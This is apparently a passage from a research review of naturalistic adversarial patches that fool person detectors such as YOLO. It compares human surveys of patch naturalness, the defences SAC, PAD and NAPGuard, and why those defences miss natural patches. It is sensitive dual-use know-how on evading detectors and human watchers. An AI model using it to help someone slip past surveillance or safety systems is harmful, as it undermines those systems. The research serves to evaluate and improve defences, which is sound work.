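The simplest test is to show people the patch by itself. Hu and colleagues asked 24 people which patches looked natural. In the examples they show, their own patches got 67% and 75% of the votes, the patch by Thys and colleagues got 8%, and one by Wu and colleagues got 50%. In a second group of 24, another GAN patch got 63% and a real photograph of a dog got 100%.

Lin and colleagues asked 114 people the same question and got a very different result for the GAN patches. Only 14% called Hu's patch natural, compared with 69% for the diffusion patch and 3% for the one by Thys and colleagues. These percentages correspond to 16, 79 and 3 people out of 114, which suggests that each came from a single picture. The participants had first seen examples of what the researchers meant by "naturalistic". Both surveys found that generated patches look more natural than unconstrained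 ones, but scores from different surveys can't be compared.

Looking natural doesn't guarantee that a patch will go unnoticed, and people can miss even an odd-looking one in a busy street. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) comes closer to testing whether people notice. Its 126 participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated it on a five-point scale. But they knew they were judging naturalness, so they were probably more alert to oddities than a passer-by or a guard would be.

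*Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) describes patches meant to go unnoticed, each matched to the background of a single picture. The method places the patch where the classifier is most sensitive and uses a series of GANs to refine it from coarse to fine. A user evaluation in the paper supports the claim that people tend to miss these patches. This approach can't produce a universal patch, because a universal patch has to work on backgrounds the attacker has never seen.

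A patch can at least blend into one kind of setting and still work. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) generates patterns from descriptions such as "a picture of a desert grid style" and repeats them across a T-shirt. Two such patterns, one for deserts and one resembling the ocean, lowered YOLOv5's mAP on INRIA from 91.5% to an average of 19.9%. An abstract pattern is easier to pass off as ordinary than a picture of a dog, because people don't expect its details to be in particular places.

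Software may overlook a patch even when anyone looking at the shirt would notice the picture on it. Lin and colleagues tested three patches against Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence that finds patches and blanks them out. SAC raised YOLOv2's AP from 2.7% to 24.5% with the patch by Thys and colleagues, and from 12.1% to 16.3% with the GAN patch. With the diffusion patch, AP stayed at 11.6%.

### Why patch finders miss natural patches

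Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in ordinary and natural patches and found little difference. Many researchers had believed that defences detect ordinary patches by their high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and miss natural patches because their fine detail resembles the surroundings.

They propose that the natural patches are unlike the ones the defences learned from. To test this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of pictures and is 0 when those statistics are identical. For attacks on Faster R-CNN, the three ordinary kinds of patch were 57 to 75 from each other, while the natural kinds were 149 to 173 from them. The natural kinds were also farther from clean pictures than the ordinary ones were, so "natural" here refers only to how they look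 to people.

An exception among the ordinary patches supports the explanation and suggests that being unfamiliar is enough for a patch to evade the defence NAPGuard, whether or not it looks like an ordinary picture. Against YOLOv2, the texture attack TC-EGA produced a pattern that didn't look natural and was far from the other ordinary patches in FID. It evaded NAPGuard better than the diffusion patch did, with an AP of 47.5% compared with 55.9%.

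Retraining the defences on more varied patches also helped. Retraining NAPGuard raised the AP with the diffusion patch from 71.4% to 85.7%, but it had probably seen that patch in training, so results on new patches are better evidence. The adversarial cloak by Wu and colleagues, which is not a natural-looking patch, had reduced the AP under SAC to 4.2%. After SAC was retrained on other patches, the AP was 71.3%. If high frequencies made patches detectable, SAC should have detected the cloak before retraining.

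The failures look worse for the defender than they are. The table gives the AP for people before and after three defences:

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9% | 52.4% | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Hu and colleagues (GAN) | 73.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Lin and colleagues (diffusion) | 71.2% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 74.0% |

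With SAC, the detector found people more reliably when they carried the GAN patch than when they carried an ordinary one, even though SAC did nothing against the GAN patch. PAD raised AP by 9.7 points on the GAN patch and by 34.5 points on the patch by Thys and colleagues, but the GAN patch had lowered AP much less to begin with. If the AP on clean pictures was about 93%, PAD recovered half of the loss from the GAN patch and 58% of the loss from the other. NAPGuard was the only defense against which a natural patch, the diffusion one, did as well as the best of these ordinary patches. An attacker who cares only about the detector would usually still choose a garish, ordinary patch, and a natural one makes sense mainly when people are watching too.
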